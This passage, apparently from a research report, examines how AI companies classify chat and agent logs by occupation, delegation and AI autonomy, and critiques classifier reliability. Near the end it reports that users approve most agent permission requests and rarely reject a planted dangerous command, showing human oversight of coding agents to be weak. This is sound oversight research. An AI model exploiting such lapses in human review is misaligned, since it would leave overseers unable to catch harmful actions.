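Most of the improvement comes from the first merger. Going from 37 categories to nine hardly brings any log closer to the survey, so confusion between similar labels does not fully explain the remaining disagreement. With nine categories, the OpenAI and Anthropic logs agree closely with each other but only moderately with the survey, though a correlation over nine points can depend heavily on one or two of them. Microsoft's log remains the outlier at every level, perhaps because its data come from a free search assistant in 2024.

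The survey is an imperfect benchmark. People report their own use, and they may overlook AI that is built into other software. Each respondent saw only ten activities, so a lawyer who constantly edits with AI couldn't report it unless editing was among the ten for lawyers. The survey's 0.1 percent for editing is therefore partly a product of its design, and the true extent of AI-assisted editing is surely much higher. The Anthropic figures have limits too. They come from its March 2025 release, which predates the first survey wave, and Bick and colleagues had to convert them from tasks to intermediate activities, splitting a task's count equally when it was linked to several activities. No platform's users are a cross-section of American workers. A low correlation between the survey and a log shows that they can't both be accurate measures of the same thing, but it doesn't show how much of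 the error is in each.

### Wider jobs or poor matches

OpenAI's July 2026 study could test whether a message's task identifies its sender's occupation, because Chin and Richmond knew users' stated roles. They classified 61.5 percent of work messages as generic, 21.8 percent as belonging to the sender's own occupation and 16.8 percent as belonging to another. The 43.5 percent in their headline is the share of non-generic messages that belonged to another occupation, so it leaves out most work messages.

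Only a little more than a fifth of work messages matched the sender's own occupation specifically, even though the matching rules were fairly generous. An activity counted as the sender's own if O*NET linked it to their occupation, or if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.80 to that of a linked activity. An activity counted as generic if it resembled the work of most of the occupation groups. The researchers also moved some activities into the generic class by hand, including editing written materials.

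Chin and Richmond read the 16.8 percent as a sign that jobs are widening. A salesperson who once passed a customer dataset to an analyst can now explore it with ChatGPT. They found more of this crossover in small workspaces, where there may be no specialist to ask. Among users who sent a typical number of messages, crossover made up 18.9 percent of messages in workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3 percent in those with more than 100. Among the heaviest users, there was no steady trend with workspace size.

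Errors in the matching could also produce these figures. Calculating financial data ranks among the three most common finance tasks in all seven of the other occupation groups, and sales staff, who do it most, have presumably always worked out prices and discounts. Of the marketers' messages that matched customer-experience work, 70.8 percent concerned discussing goods or services with customers, which is also a normal part of marketing. Designers often crossed into marketing by creating marketing materials. These examples look more like tasks missing from O*NET's lists than new duties. The difference between small and large workspaces doesn't show which explanation is right, since people in small firms probably had broader jobs before AI as well.

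If the salesperson has stopped consulting the analyst, an AI and a non-specialist now make an evaluation that a specialist used to make, much as when the clinic manager stopped asking the senior nurse. If the salesperson always did such calculations, no judgment has moved from one person to another. Chin and Richmond acknowledge that their data don't show how the same people would have divided their work without AI.

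Other data could help distinguish jobs that AI has widened from errors in matching messages to occupations. A researcher could take emails and documents that designers produced before they had AI and run them through the same classifier. Three quarters of designers' occupation-specific messages to ChatGPT count as another occupation's work. If the share is about the same in their old files, AI hasn't widened the job. Following new users would also help, because people who are learning to take on unfamiliar work should send more messages that match other occupations as the months pass, whereas matching errors should appear from the first week. Researchers could also ask a sample of senders, soon after the chat, which of their duties it served and who would have done the work otherwise. The examples above suggest that at least part of the 16.8 percent would turn out to be matching error.

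### The missing managers

Anthropic found a similar puzzle when it surveyed Claude users in 2026. Managers were 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. In computing and mathematics, both shares were roughly 30 percent.

Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for tasks other than management itself, and notes that many respondents named judgment and management as things AI lacks. If that is right, managers keep the decisions and hand over the paperwork. But in the survey by Bick and colleagues, people who direct operations often say they use AI for that work, so classifiers may be missing it. A manager who pastes in two budget proposals and asks for a comparison is preparing a decision, but a classifier may label the request as financial data analysis. Part of the gap may also come from who chose to answer the survey, or from managers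 having fewer sessions each.

Anthropic could check this, because it linked respondents to samples of their own sessions. It could see which tasks the classifier assigned to the managers' sessions and ask some of the managers what those sessions were for. Until someone does this, the 4 percent figure is poor evidence that managers are making their own decisions rather than leaving them to AI.

### Choosing a matching scheme

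The safest level of detail for such statistics is the finest one at which people who label the same conversations blind still agree. On present evidence, that level is much broader than a single O*NET task. But a regulator who wants to know about a particular job, such as nursing, would learn very little from such broad categories, because many occupations share them. According to OpenAI's 2025 paper, as quoted in the blog post *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, "Getting Information" and "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" are among the five most common activities in nearly all occupations.

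Bick and colleagues suggest leaving O*NET's purposes aside and classifying chats by basic activities such as writing or analysing data. This requires only information that the text can provide. Their own survey gives the approach some support. When they asked about basic activities in earlier waves, writing was the most common one that AI assisted, in line with OpenAI's logs.

If a publisher wants to report occupations, a generic class prevents the worst errors. Without one, every reworded email has to be assigned to an occupation, and other people's work is counted as the work of editors and writers. The generic share and the list of activities that researchers moved by hand should appear next to the occupational figures, because both affect the result. For example, dropping the generic messages raises OpenAI's figure from 16.8 to 43.5 percent.

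Linking conversations to the occupations users state is more reliable than inferring those occupations. However, it covers only users who gave an occupation, and that occupation may be out of date. Publishers should also be careful about showing the occupation to the classifier. A model that reads "manager" may label everything as management, which would hide tasks that belong to other occupations. Publishers can check for this by attaching false occupations to a small test set and counting how many labels change.

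Allowing several labels per conversation matters most when the aim is to find decisions. The clinic manager's ranking session was mostly about the wording of an invitation, so a scheme that allows only one label may well record the editing and miss the ranking. Microsoft's method could record both, although with equal division the ranking would count as only half a conversation. Handa and colleagues found that allowing up to three tasks made little difference to their overall results. But a total dominated by software and writing can stay the same while rare and consequential uses appear or vanish. To track those uses, it is better to count every conversation in which the AI evaluates a person, whatever else the conversation contains.

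## Labelling a conversation as delegation or collaboration

A task label can show that a conversation is about hiring or nursing, but not how the user and the AI divided the work. The companies use a second set of labels for that. Anthropic sorts conversations into automation, its word for delegation, and augmentation, its word for collaboration. Google uses different labels and reports far less automation than Anthropic does. To tell whether that gap reflects a difference in how people behave, a reader needs to know what each label means and how reliably a classifier can apply it.

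### Five patterns in two groups

Handa and colleagues had Claude assign each conversation one of five patterns. The examples are theirs.

| Pattern | Group | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over the whole task with minimal interaction | Asks for technical documentation to be put into Markdown format |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Goes back and forth, mainly reporting what happened | Pastes in an error from a Python script, tries the fix, reports a new error |
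| Task iteration | Augmentation | Goes back and forth, refining the AI's output | Asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics |
| Learning | Augmentation | Seeks an explanation, not a finished task | Asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Has the AI check the user's own work | Asks whether the logic of a database query is correct |

If a conversation contains several patterns, Claude picks the most frequent one. The prompt includes instructions to answer "None" liberally, because only some conversations will show a pattern. Even so, Claude found a pattern in about 97 percent of the first sample. Some of those conversations probably contained little evidence either way.

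### Why a feedback loop counts as automation

The prompt defines a feedback loop as a conversation in which the person mainly provides "feedback from the environment", and Handa and colleagues found that the vast majority of these conversations involved coding and debugging. Someone who pastes in an error message passes on what the computer produced, and Claude still diagnoses the fault and chooses the fix, so the repeated exchanges can look more collaborative than they are. A coding agent that runs the program itself can read the same error without anyone pasting it in, and the conversation then becomes directive. Both patterns count as automation, so this change doesn't change the headline figure.

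The grouping works less well when the user's feedback contains a judgment. A user who writes "The total is wrong because refunds aren't income" is reporting a result but also setting a rule. Under the prompt's wording, this should count as task iteration, so the classifier has to detect the rule within a single sentence. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes feedback loops more loosely, as users automating tasks and giving feedback "as needed", which would also fit a manager who rejects four drafts of a letter.

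*The AI Skills Shift* (2026) reuses Anthropic's data but counts feedback loops as augmentation. It reports 78.7 percent augmentation and 21.3 percent automation, and concludes that people overwhelmingly use AI to enhance human work. Feedback loops account for 32.5 points of that total. Under Anthropic's grouping, the same data would show 46.2 percent augmentation and 53.8 percent automation, so the paper's conclusion depends on where it put one category. (Its percentages describe patterns at the level of tasks, so they don't match Anthropic's shares of conversations.)

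Anthropic's figures for November 2025 class 45 percent of conversations as automation, and feedback loops make up about 13 of those 45 percentage points. Counting feedback loops as augmentation instead would lower automation to about 32 percent. Anthropic's charts show the share of each of the five interaction types, so readers can regroup them.

For a study of displaced judgment, validation is a more serious problem than the feedback loop. Suppose the clinic manager ranks the applicants herself, asks the assistant to check her ranking, and drops one applicant on its advice. She has let the AI make an evaluation that she or the senior nurse would otherwise have made, but the conversation counts as augmentation. A learning conversation can also supply the criteria for a decision, for example if she asks what matters most in a nurse's references.

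Conversely, users may hand over little judgment in a directive conversation. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of translating a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. The report therefore rates AI autonomy separately. The automation share mainly indicates how much work users hand over, which may have little to do with how many decisions they hand over.

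### The other companies' labels

Suppose the manager asks for a rejection letter, asks for a warmer tone, and sends the result. Under Anthropic's scheme, this is task iteration, which counts as augmentation. Under OpenAI's scheme of asking, doing and expressing, both messages would probably count as "doing", because each requests a piece of writing. "Doing" and "asking" are therefore poor stand-ins for automation and augmentation.

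Microsoft labels the user's goal and the AI's action separately, and comparing the two labels gives useful evidence about who carried out the work. If both are "edit documents", the AI did the editing the user wanted done. But if the AI only explains how to print a document, the user still does the printing. This comparison has an advantage over Anthropic's scheme because it doesn't depend on the number of messages, but it doesn't show who decided what a document should say.

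Iscenko and colleagues use five labels for the user's intent at Google:

- Task automation: the AI carries out the core task, or a major part of it, from start to finish.
- Partial drafting and generation: the AI produces a substantial draft or component that the user still has to edit, fill in or build into something larger.
- Review and refinement: the AI mainly edits or checks something a person produced.
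- Ideation and strategy: the AI acts as a thought partner.
- Information retrieval and learning: the user wants facts or instructions related to a task.

A Gemini model assigns one of these labels to the summary of a cluster of similar conversations. The model also receives the occupation and O*NET task that Google has already matched to the cluster, and it labels the AI's role in relation to that task. Errors in task matching can therefore cause errors in measuring automation. If Google matched the manager's letter to writing correspondence, the AI would have done nearly the whole task, but if Google matched it to recruiting staff, the same letter would be a partial draft.

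### Under 10 percent, 45 percent and 77 percent

| | Google | Claude.ai | Anthropic's business API traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation share | Under 10 percent | 45 percent | 77 percent |
| What counts | Doing the matched task from start to finish | Directive and feedback loop | Directive and feedback loop |
| What the model labels | Summary of a cluster | Whole conversation | One prompt and its response |
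| Coverage | Non-routine cognitive work | Work, coursework and personal use | Mostly work |
| Data from | April 2026 | November 2025 | August 2025 |

Google's figure covers only non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design. In routine cognitive work, the automation share is more than a quarter. Non-routine cognitive tasks make up 65 percent of Google's work interactions, and routine cognitive tasks about 21 percent. If the automation share is 10 percent for non-routine cognitive tasks, 27 percent for routine ones, and 5 percent for the remaining manual and interpersonal work, then the share across all work is 0.65 × 10 + 0.21 × 27 + 0.14 × 5, or about 13 percent. These inputs are rough, but 13 percent is a fairer starting point for a comparison with Claude.ai.

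Different definitions could explain most of the remaining gap. Google has no category for feedback loops, and its model might well label debugging as review or information retrieval. Excluding feedback loops lowers Claude.ai's share from 45 percent to 32 percent. To reach 13 percent, Google's model would have to give about three in five directive conversations another label, most likely partial drafting. That is plausible, since Handa and colleagues found that most directive conversations involved writing and other content generation, and a piece of writing is rarely a whole O*NET task.

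Labelling clusters instead of individual conversations could also explain the difference. For example, there might be ten clusters of equal size, with users handing over the task completely in 40 percent of the conversations in nine clusters and 90 percent in the tenth. Labelling each conversation would give an automation share of 45 percent. Labelling each cluster by its most common intent would give 10 percent, because only one cluster has a majority of delegated conversations. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster may contain several intents. The summaries also concentrate on the professional task and the specialised knowledge involved, so much of the evidence about how users interacted with the AI may be lost before the model chooses a label.

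The users also differ. Only 46 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 were for work, and the rest included coursework, where students may hand over whole problems. Google's sample leaves out the content of paid API requests, which probably include much of the automation that businesses have built. But either the definition or the unit could account for most of the gap even if users behaved the same way, so the figures are not good evidence that Google's users delegate less than Anthropic's.

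Google and Anthropic could measure the effects of definition and unit separately if each applied its own scheme to the same sample of conversations, first by conversation and then by cluster. The sample could come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that Iscenko and colleagues already used to check their classifier for work use.

The gap between Claude.ai and the API is easier to interpret, because Anthropic uses the same five patterns for both. In August 2025, automation was 49 percent on Claude.ai and 77 percent in the API. Businesses use the API for automated processes, but the API figure is also higher because Anthropic analyses each prompt and response alone. It does this because nothing links an API request to earlier exchanges. A ten-round conversation with a company's help-desk chatbot can therefore enter the data as several separate records, each with hardly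 any back-and-forth. Anthropic could estimate this effect by splitting Claude.ai conversations into single exchanges and labelling them again. The users and their requests would be the same, so any rise in automation would come from the splitting.

### Anthropic's split over time

The table gives percentages of Claude.ai conversations. The first two rows describe the same sample, which later reports date to January 2025.

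| Data from | Automation | Directive alone | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, as first published | 43 | | 57 |
| December 2024, as restated in 2026 | 41 | 27 | 56 |
| August 2025 | 49 | 39 | 47 |
| November 2025 | 45 | 32 | 52 |

The percentages in the first version add up to 100, apparently because they leave out conversations that fit no pattern. Comparing the original 43 percent with November's 45 therefore understates the increase, which is four points on the restated basis. Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

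When automation overtook augmentation in August, Appel and colleagues suggested that better models or growing confidence in delegating might explain it. Three months later, augmentation was ahead again. In their January 2026 report, they suggested that new features, including file creation and memory that persists between conversations, may have made use more collaborative. They also judged that the August spike had overstated how quickly automation was growing.

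Anthropic also changed the classifier, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the previous report to Claude Sonnet 4 for the August data. When it relabelled the August conversations with Sonnet 3.7, automation came out at 45 percent instead of 49. The new classifier could therefore explain up to half of the eight-point rise since the first sample, but not all of it, because Appel and colleagues still found a significant rise in directive conversations across a wide range of occupations.

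Anthropic switched the labelling model again for the November data, to Sonnet 4.5. Appel and colleagues note that different models can produce different classifications and describe the effects as modest. Automation fell by four points from August to November, as much as the previous switch had moved the figure. Directive conversations fell by seven points, so behaviour may well have changed. But nobody can tell how much of the fall came from users without relabelling the August data with Sonnet 4.5.

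When work moves between products, overall trends in delegation can be misread even if every conversation is labelled correctly. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code accounted for a growing share of traffic. Augmentation rose on both, but this does not show that people were delegating less overall, because work was moving to the API, where automation was more common.

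Suppose 80 of every 100 interactions happen on Claude.ai and 20 through the API, and 45 percent of the Claude.ai interactions and 75 percent of the API interactions are automated. The overall automated share is 51 percent. Later, Claude.ai has 60 interactions and the API has 40, and the automated shares have fallen to 44 percent and 70 percent. The overall share has still risen to about 54 percent, because more of the interactions now go through the API.

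Claude Code also divides coding work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks, so one request from a programmer may produce many records. A combined figure would need a common unit, such as a completed piece of work, to show whether delegation had increased.

### How classification errors change a share

A short formula shows how a new classifier can change a published share. Sensitivity is the proportion of truly delegated conversations that the classifier labels as delegation. Specificity is the proportion of the other conversations that it correctly labels as something else. Then

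observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The observed share of delegation includes both correctly labelled delegation and collaboration mislabelled as delegation. Suppose people always delegate in 40 percent of conversations, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. The observed share is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 38 percent. If a new classifier has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 85 percent, the observed share becomes 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6, or 41 percent. Delegation appears to rise by three percentage points because the classifier changed, even though people's behaviour didn't.

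Errors can also hide real changes. With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, a ten-point increase in true delegation raises the observed share by only seven points. An analyst who knows both rates can correct for this by rearranging the formula:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At those rates, an observed share of 45 percent implies a true share of 50 percent. If the specificity were 85 percent, the same observed share would imply a true share of about 46 percent. Anthropic's reports don't give either rate for the automation label, so outsiders can't make this correction.

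A classifier's error rate can change when the mix of tasks changes, because some tasks are harder to label than others. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how users evaluate language models, used a classifier to label users' messages as collaborative or directive. The classifier's agreement with the human consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.395 for messages about writing outreach texts but 0.199 for messages about generating images. If image requests became more common, the classifier's overall accuracy would probably fall even if nobody altered the model or the prompt.

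### Whether people agree on the labels

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations and judged that Claude had chosen the best pattern in 90.7 percent of them. As in their check of the task labels, the raters were reviewing Claude's choices. Handa and colleagues don't report how often two people working independently would choose the same pattern. Iscenko and colleagues don't report human agreement for Google's intent labels either, although they do for their work, occupation and time-use categories.

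Studies of similar labels suggest that agreement would be moderate. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, three people labelled 100 messages as collaborative or directive, using the same definitions as the classifier. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that can be used with more than two raters, was 0.506. Anthropic's raters would see whole conversations, which might help, but would have to choose among five patterns instead of two.

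*Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) had two people and six language models classify the role of AI in trial records. On average, 7.6 of the 8 agreed on whether the AI served as a tool, but only 4.1 agreed on "human-on-the-loop", in which a person supervises the system. The models answered "uncertain" less often than the human reviewers did. Claude's very low rate of "None" answers may reflect the same tendency among models, in which case Anthropic's figures include guesses that a careful person would not have made.

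Agreement between two models is a poor substitute for human coding. *Measuring Cognitive Engagement in Collaborative Discourse with an Extended ICAP Framework* (2026) compared human and model ratings of how deeply participants engaged in a discussion. Using criteria that people had developed, the models agreed closely with one another (weighted kappas of about 0.85 to 0.89) but less well with the human coders. Refining the criteria for the human coders did little to help the models.

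### Right labels for the wrong reasons

A classifier could agree closely with people and still not measure delegation. Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons* that agreement establishes reliability but not construct validity, because a model can reach the right label through a shortcut, a feature of the text that tends to accompany the concept. The paper cites a study of speed dates in which ChatGPT and human raters judged attraction from transcripts. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the raters had treated negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, which it wasn't in these conversations.

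*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a language model to label whether users had completed their tasks in WildChat conversations. Two human annotators agreed on only 62 percent of labels, with a kappa of 0.25. Apart from simple errors, the classifier's labels mostly reflected how concrete the task was, and some conversations, such as an exchange of greetings, had no task to complete.

Conversation length can mislead anyone labelling delegation, though it is probably the most tempting shortcut. A user who types "continue" ten times has a long conversation but contributes no judgment. Another user writes one message that specifies every choice that matters and gets back exactly what it describes. A classifier that relied on length would mislabel the first conversation as collaboration and the second as delegation. Human coders in a hurry might make the same mistake, and their kappa could be high because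 they all made it.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Pita describes studies in which GPT-4 looked for appeals to authority in online comments. When researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each moral theme, GPT-4 found only about 15 of every 100 comments that human coders had marked. When they showed it all the themes at once, it marked far too many comments. Anthropic shows Claude all five patterns and asks for the main one. Asking about each pattern separately could produce quite different shares, and this would be easy to test.

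Pita's remedy, which he calls grain calibration, is to break a concept into the parts that its theory requires. The model answers a yes-or-no question about each part and quotes the passage that supports its answer. An explicit rule then combines the answers into a label. For the delegation of decisions, the questions might be:

- Did the user leave an important choice open?
- Did the AI make that choice?
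- Did the user accept, reject or change it for a stated reason?
- Did the user's later messages only report results, such as errors?

Under a simple rule, a decision would count as delegated if the answers to the first two questions are yes and the answer to the third is no. The fourth question would separate feedback loops from other cases. Under this rule, ten messages saying "continue" wouldn't turn delegation into collaboration, and a full specification wouldn't count as handing over the decision. Researchers can also fit the weight of each answer to human labels and compare the weights with the theory. If nearly all the weight fell on the fourth question, the classifier would mostly be detecting debugging.

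The method makes errors easier to trace, but Pita outlines it and leaves a full demonstration to later work. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026), which applies the method to a Portuguese model, notes that such a test doesn't establish criterion validity. A classifier might answer all four questions correctly and still miss the manager who says nothing in the chat but overrules the ranking afterward.

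### A test protocol

A publisher should start by having two people independently label the same random sample of conversations, without seeing the model's labels and with the option to answer "can't tell". The sample should cover each product and the main kinds of task. The publisher should then report kappa and a table of which patterns the coders confused. Directive conversations and feedback loops both count as automation, so confusing them leaves the automation share unchanged, but confusing feedback loops with task iteration moves conversations between automation and augmentation. If people can't agree on a distinction after discussing the definitions, the publisher should merge or redefine the categories before asking a model to apply them.

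The agreed labels become a frozen test set, which nobody uses to improve the prompt. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, is a good example. It developed its instructions for labellers in stages, settled on 100 reference labels for each task, and then tested 9 to 11 language models, each with two to four wordings of the prompt. But 100 conversations are too few to track a trend. If 100 conversations in the test set are not delegated and the classifier gets 90 of them right, the margin of error on its specificity is about six points, which is larger than the drop from 90 to 85 percent that produced the false trend above. With 1,000 such conversations, the margin is about two points.

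The test set should also include pairs that show whether the classifier relies on shortcuts such as length, for example a long conversation in which the user exercises no judgment and a short one with a detailed specification. Because products and users' habits change, the publisher needs to add a newly coded sample at each release and report the classifier's results on it separately. Otherwise the classifier could keep its score on old chats while getting worse at labelling current ones.

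Each time the classifier changes, the publisher should relabel the old data with the new model. The change in the published share then splits into two parts:

change = (new model on old data − old model on old data) + (new model on new data − new model on old data)

The first bracket is the effect of changing the classifier, and the second is the change in the conversations. If Sonnet 4.5 had classified 46 percent of the August data as automation, compared with Sonnet 4's 49 percent, three points of the four-point fall to November would have come from the classifier and only one from the conversations. If privacy rules require the company to delete old conversations, it can run both models on the current sample before retiring the older model, as Anthropic did in August 2025.

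## Measuring who makes the decisions in a conversation

A user who types "translate this document" asks the AI to do the whole job, so Anthropic counts the conversation as automation. Yet in Anthropic's June 2026 data, translations, calculations and question-and-answer exchanges have some of the lowest AI autonomy scores of any output. Researchers have therefore had to build other measures to find out who makes the decisions.

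### Delegation and discretion

Delegation is how much of the work the user hands over, and discretion is how much the AI is free to decide while doing its part. Four requests from the clinic manager show that either can be high without the other.

| | AI has little to decide | AI has much to decide |
|---|---|---|
| User hands over the whole task | "Translate this leaflet into Polish" | "Build a website for the clinic" |
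| User and AI share the task | They work through a staffing-cost calculation step by step | She ranks the applicants, asks which one to drop and follows the advice |

The automation share distinguishes the rows of this table, whereas displaced judgment depends on the columns.

Appel and colleagues classed 64 percent of business API records from November 2025 as directive, compared with 32 percent of Claude.ai conversations, but found that Claude.ai users gave the AI more autonomy on average. One common API job is sorting emails into labels that the business has already defined, which leaves Claude little to decide. Part of the difference in autonomy may arise because each API record is a single exchange and so contains fewer decisions to observe. Even so, a higher automation share did not mean that Claude made more of the decisions.

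Discretion doesn't measure importance either. An agent that builds a website makes hundreds of choices about layout, while an assistant that answers "Should I report my colleague?" may make only one.

### The AI autonomy score

For the AI autonomy score, Claude reads a transcript and rates how much decision-making the user delegated to it, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Appel and colleagues had Claude reason in writing first because that made the ratings substantially more accurate. The average across nearly a million Claude.ai conversations was 3.4. Software development and personal life management both averaged about 3.5, but users probably delegated different kinds of decisions in each. A programmer may let Claude choose how to write a function, while someone planning a difficult week may let it choose what to give up.

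The June 2026 report found more variation between kinds of output. Apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest, since each requires choosing among many possible designs. Anthropic also found higher scores in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 output types. The average gap was 0.37 points across all conversations and 0.53 for scripts and code snippets.

About two thirds of the average gap, or roughly 0.25 points, came from people handing over the same work more fully in Claude Code. Blog posts, for example, took 13 rounds in chat but a single prompt in Claude Code. The rest of the gap came from a different mix of outputs. Better models don't explain the whole gap. Opus, Anthropic's more capable model, handled 54 percent of Claude Code sessions and 10 percent of the others. But among conversations that used the smaller Sonnet model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points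 higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. People may also open Claude Code because they already intend to hand the job over, in which case the product reflects that choice more than it causes it.

An average gap of 0.37 could mean that 37 of every 100 conversations moved up one level, or that about 12 of every 100 moved up three. The second would be much more worrying for anyone tracking displaced judgment, so publishers should report the share of conversations at each level.

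The validation supports only broad comparisons, such as ranking building a website above translating a leaflet. Appel and colleagues compared the ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts from users who had submitted feedback, and tested mainly for "directional accuracy". This is too limited a test to interpret a change of a tenth of a point between two reports.

The classifier might also be treating the length of a session as a sign of autonomy. Across output types in chat and Cowork, the average score rises with the median number of tokens (a correlation of 0.68). This could be because bigger jobs contain more choices, but the same correlation would appear if Claude rated outputs as more autonomous just because they were long. Anthropic could test this with pairs of one-prompt sessions of equal length, one with a vague request and one with a detailed specification.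 If the scores within each pair barely differed, that would suggest the classifier is measuring length.

### Counting decisions one by one

A single rating for a session can't show which decisions the user kept. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applies a more detailed method to about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in a session, separates planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) from execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributes each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

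This comes closer to the definition of displaced judgment than any other log measure so far, because it records who made each choice. The percentages for planning and execution are best reported separately, because a combined figure depends on how finely the classifier divides the work. Suppose a session contains 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, and the user makes the typical share of each, which is 7 of the first and 8 of the second. The user has then made 30 percent of all the decisions. If the classifier had split the same execution work into 90 decisions, with the user still making 20 percent of them, the combined figure would have been 25 percent, although nobody behaved differently.

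The study also shows why the amount of work an agent does alone is a poor guide to who decides. Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average. In sessions where it made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, it took about 16, which fits the idea that longer runs mean less human judgment. But it averaged about 5 actions per prompt in sessions with apparent novices and 12 with apparent experts. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has no experience with Python but spells out the rules a script must apply to reconcile the accounts. Claude can do a long run of work for such a user because she has already made the important decisions.

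Two errors could inflate the users' share of decisions. The first is to ignore who chose the options. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most common reason Claude Code stopped on its own, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the user picks the second of three, the classifier will presumably credit the user with a planning decision, even though Claude ruled out every other approach. Moon and Boudreaux would call this agenda control. The second error is to miss decisions that nobody mentions. If Claude writes a script that silently drops incomplete patient records, it has made a decision about the data, but the classifier may not list it.

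Anthropic checked some of its labels against automatic records, and more than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. But no automatic record shows who made a decision, so the 70 and 20 percent figures can't be checked this way. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which the agent runs without a person in the session. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity, and users would make the fewest decisions there while the agent works.

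### What long agent sessions hide

In a chat, users exert most of their influence through their messages, but a typical Claude Code session has only about four user turns, and much of the user's influence may come from outside them. For example, users can put instructions in project files that the agent loads at the start. A rater that overlooked such a file would credit Claude with choices the user made weeks earlier. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with developers, describes oversight work before, during and after an agent's run, including planning with the agent and monitoring it in real time. If a developer watches for ten minutes and sees nothing wrong, the log contains no record of that monitoring.

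Running time is easy to measure but ambiguous. The 99.9th-percentile Claude Code turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. More ambitious tasks lengthen turns, but faster models shorten them, as do subagents, which are other AI agents that the main agent starts to do part of the work. Turns could therefore get shorter even as users delegated more.

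Subagents also make it harder to tell who gave an instruction. They appear in 48 percent of the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat*, and the main agent writes their instructions. A classifier that treated these as a user's prompts would overcount human direction. Anthropic found a similar error when it had Claude judge whether a person was involved in individual API tool calls. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes found involvement that didn't exist. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, including its estimate that 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop. But a customer's staff may also review the results later in their own software, which Anthropic can't see.

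Who wrote the code is also a poor measure of who made the decisions. In 41 percent of *SWE-chat* sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that the developer saved to the project. Even in these sessions, the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. Developers kept 65 percent of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 56 percent in sessions where the developer and the agent both wrote code. They may have kept more because the agent's work was better or because they checked it less closely.

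### Approvals and interruptions

Agent logs record two kinds of oversight that ordinary chat logs lack. Users can approve or reject an action before the agent takes it, and they can interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns to around 9 percent.

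An analyst would conclude from the approvals alone that experienced users were giving up control, and from the interruptions alone that they were not. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each step and start intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more intervention. Not every interruption reflects a judgment about the work. In about 32 percent, users supplied missing context or corrections, and in 17 percent they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive.

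Interruptions are also a small part of how people resist an agent. *SWE-chat* found interruptions in 4.5 percent of turns, compared with 45.7 percent for corrections, rejections and reports of failure.

Approvals are even weaker evidence that a human made the decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests for permission to run an action but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents. A rejected plan is a much better sign that somebody read it. The 97 percent alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful reviewer who saw only harmless commands would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in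 a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result in support of its automated alternative. Even so, a recorded approval can't count as a human decision without further evidence.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have run by default in a mode where a classifier, instead of the user, checks each action. Manual approvals will fall sharply in later logs even if users are as attentive as before, so approval counts from before and after that date aren't comparable.

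Counting checks can also mislead. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing agents whose work contained silent defects, such as faulty refund logic that might not show up when the supplied example was rerun. Participants did better in the second round, apparently because they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results more accurately. They didn't check more often, so counting checks in the logs would not have shown the improvement.

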